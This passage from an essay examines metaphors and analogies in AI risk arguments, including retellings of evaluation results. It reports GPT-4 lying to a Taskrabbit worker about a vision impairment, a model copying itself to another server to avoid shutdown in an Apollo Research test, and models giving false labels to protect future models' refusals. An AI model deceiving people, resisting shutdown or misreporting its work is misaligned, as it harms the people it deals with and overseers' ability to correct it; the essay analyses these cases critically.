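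Other cases are harder to assess. For more than a decade, the US military treated "cyberspace" as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas says this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. However, attacks on computer networks might have led to the same changes whatever term the military used.

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable when officials are deciding which agency should deal with AI, but someone who uses a metaphor to predict what an AI system will do can be wrong. Critics of AI metaphors also tend to supply their own. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) blames faulty metaphors for contradictory AI policies and proposes treating AI as a "societal actor". It denies that this makes AI seem human, but "actor" suggests aims and choices that would need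 separate evidence.

A comparison can be useful in policy even where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works in which researchers look for lessons in nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many ordinary uses, is digital, and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. For example, a government can't track copies of a model as inspectors track uranium, so several proposals focus on the supply of advanced chips. The researchers compare how governments behave, so their work provides little evidence about what AI systems will want.

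### How a test changed in the retelling

A story about one experiment can mislead people much as a metaphor can. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience that GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, so it asked a worker on Taskrabbit, a website for hiring people, to do it. He said that when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

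Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this account with the transcripts. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person and gave it a Taskrabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. OpenAI's published account left out the prompts and interventions, and Harari's version followed it closely. Quanta Magazine later corrected its own description of how the researchers had intervened.

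The essay calls chatbots "improv machines" and explains that poor eyesight is a statistically likely reason for needing help with a captcha. That may be how GPT-4 made up the excuse, but the model still gave a person a false reason that served its task.

The essay treats one of Hinton's stories the same way. He told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". In the test the essay describes, the evaluation group Apollo Research had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs and that "nothing else matters". Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic report, so he and the essay may have been describing different tests.

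The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI developing a will to live and tricking people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. This conclusion goes well beyond correcting two stories, and it relies partly on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who holds that only something that has to maintain its own existence, as a living cell does, can really care about surviving. Even if he is right about caring, an agent could resist shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task. Later in 2026, Lynch and colleagues found that models gave false labels to protect refusals in future models, although nobody had told them to. Mitchell, whom the essay also quotes, is more cautious, and says that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

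### Four working rules

The debate suggests four rules for anyone who wants to use a comparison as an argument:

1. State the cause that the source and the target share.
2. Name the difference that most damages the conclusion.
3. Offer a rival comparison that a well-informed opponent would choose.
4. Derive a prediction that somebody could check.

The first two follow from Hesse's and Bartha's work on analogy. The third is a stricter form of Leong's proposal, and the fourth builds on Manheim's remark that analogies would benefit from concrete predictions. Barak gives an example of the fourth. He considers human learning a better metaphor than statistics for training neural networks. The metaphor suggests that networks, like pupils, should benefit greatly from seeing easy material before hard material, but in 2023 he had not yet seen this convincingly demonstrated. He kept the metaphor but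 stopped relying on it for that conclusion.

Hinton's tiger cub shows how the rules work together. He says people should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. A grown tiger is dangerous because it is stronger than its keepers and because it inherits a disposition to hunt, which develops however kindly they treat it. Models are certainly becoming more capable. For the comparison to hold fully, a model would also need a harmful disposition that safety training does not remove and that becomes visible only as its abilities grow.

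The difference that most weakens the comparison between an AI model and a cub is that a cub grows up by itself, while a model's weights stay fixed until developers train it again. Developers can change the next round of training if the last one went wrong. Someone who rejects the comparison would suggest a retriever puppy instead, which also grows much stronger but usually stays friendly.

The two comparisons predict different results for a series of increasingly capable models given the same safety training. If the tiger is the better comparison, the more capable models should cause harm on their own initiative more often, particularly in situations the training did not cover. If the retriever is better, the rate of such harm should stay level or fall. Researchers would have to disguise their tests, and they cannot safely test the case that most worries Hinton, in which the model is too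 powerful for anyone to stop. A rising rate would therefore be strong evidence against the retriever, but a level or falling rate would be weaker evidence against the tiger.

By this point the speaker no longer needs the tiger comparison and can say directly that safety training may leave harmful dispositions in a model, and that these may appear only when the model can act on them. Others can dispute that claim without discussing the comparison.

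### Evidence that such rules help

The evidence for rules of this kind comes from other fields. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a hostile takeover and a nurses' pay dispute. Some experts chose from a list of possible outcomes. Others described similar cases, listed the similarities and differences, rated how similar each case was and said which outcome it matched. The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

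These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 28% for chance. Experts who thought of at least two cases did better than those who thought of only one (56% against 38%), which supports looking for a rival analogy. Sticking to the procedure also seemed to matter. In 22 cases, experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time.

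But Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and experts who can recall several similar disputes may know more about disputes. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, and the unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute.

Green and Armstrong also retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague how similar projects had gone. About 40% of the teams had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012), a study of private-equity investments, likewise found that using a whole reference class of cases led to better decisions than using a few cases the investor knew well.

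Stronger evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US government sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or up to an hour of training that included advice on using comparison classes. The trained group's accuracy scores were between 6% and 12% better each year. Forecasts that people explained using comparison classes were also more accurate than others. But the training covered several other techniques, and forecasters chose when to use each one, so the results do not isolate the effect of comparison classes.

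All these studies used questions with many precedents, such as pay disputes and investments. The aims of an AI system more capable than people have no close precedent, so a forecast about them would depend largely on the choice of reference class. The rules can still help forecasters notice a missing cause or an ignored difference, but they cannot supply the record of past cases that made the forecasts in these studies more accurate.
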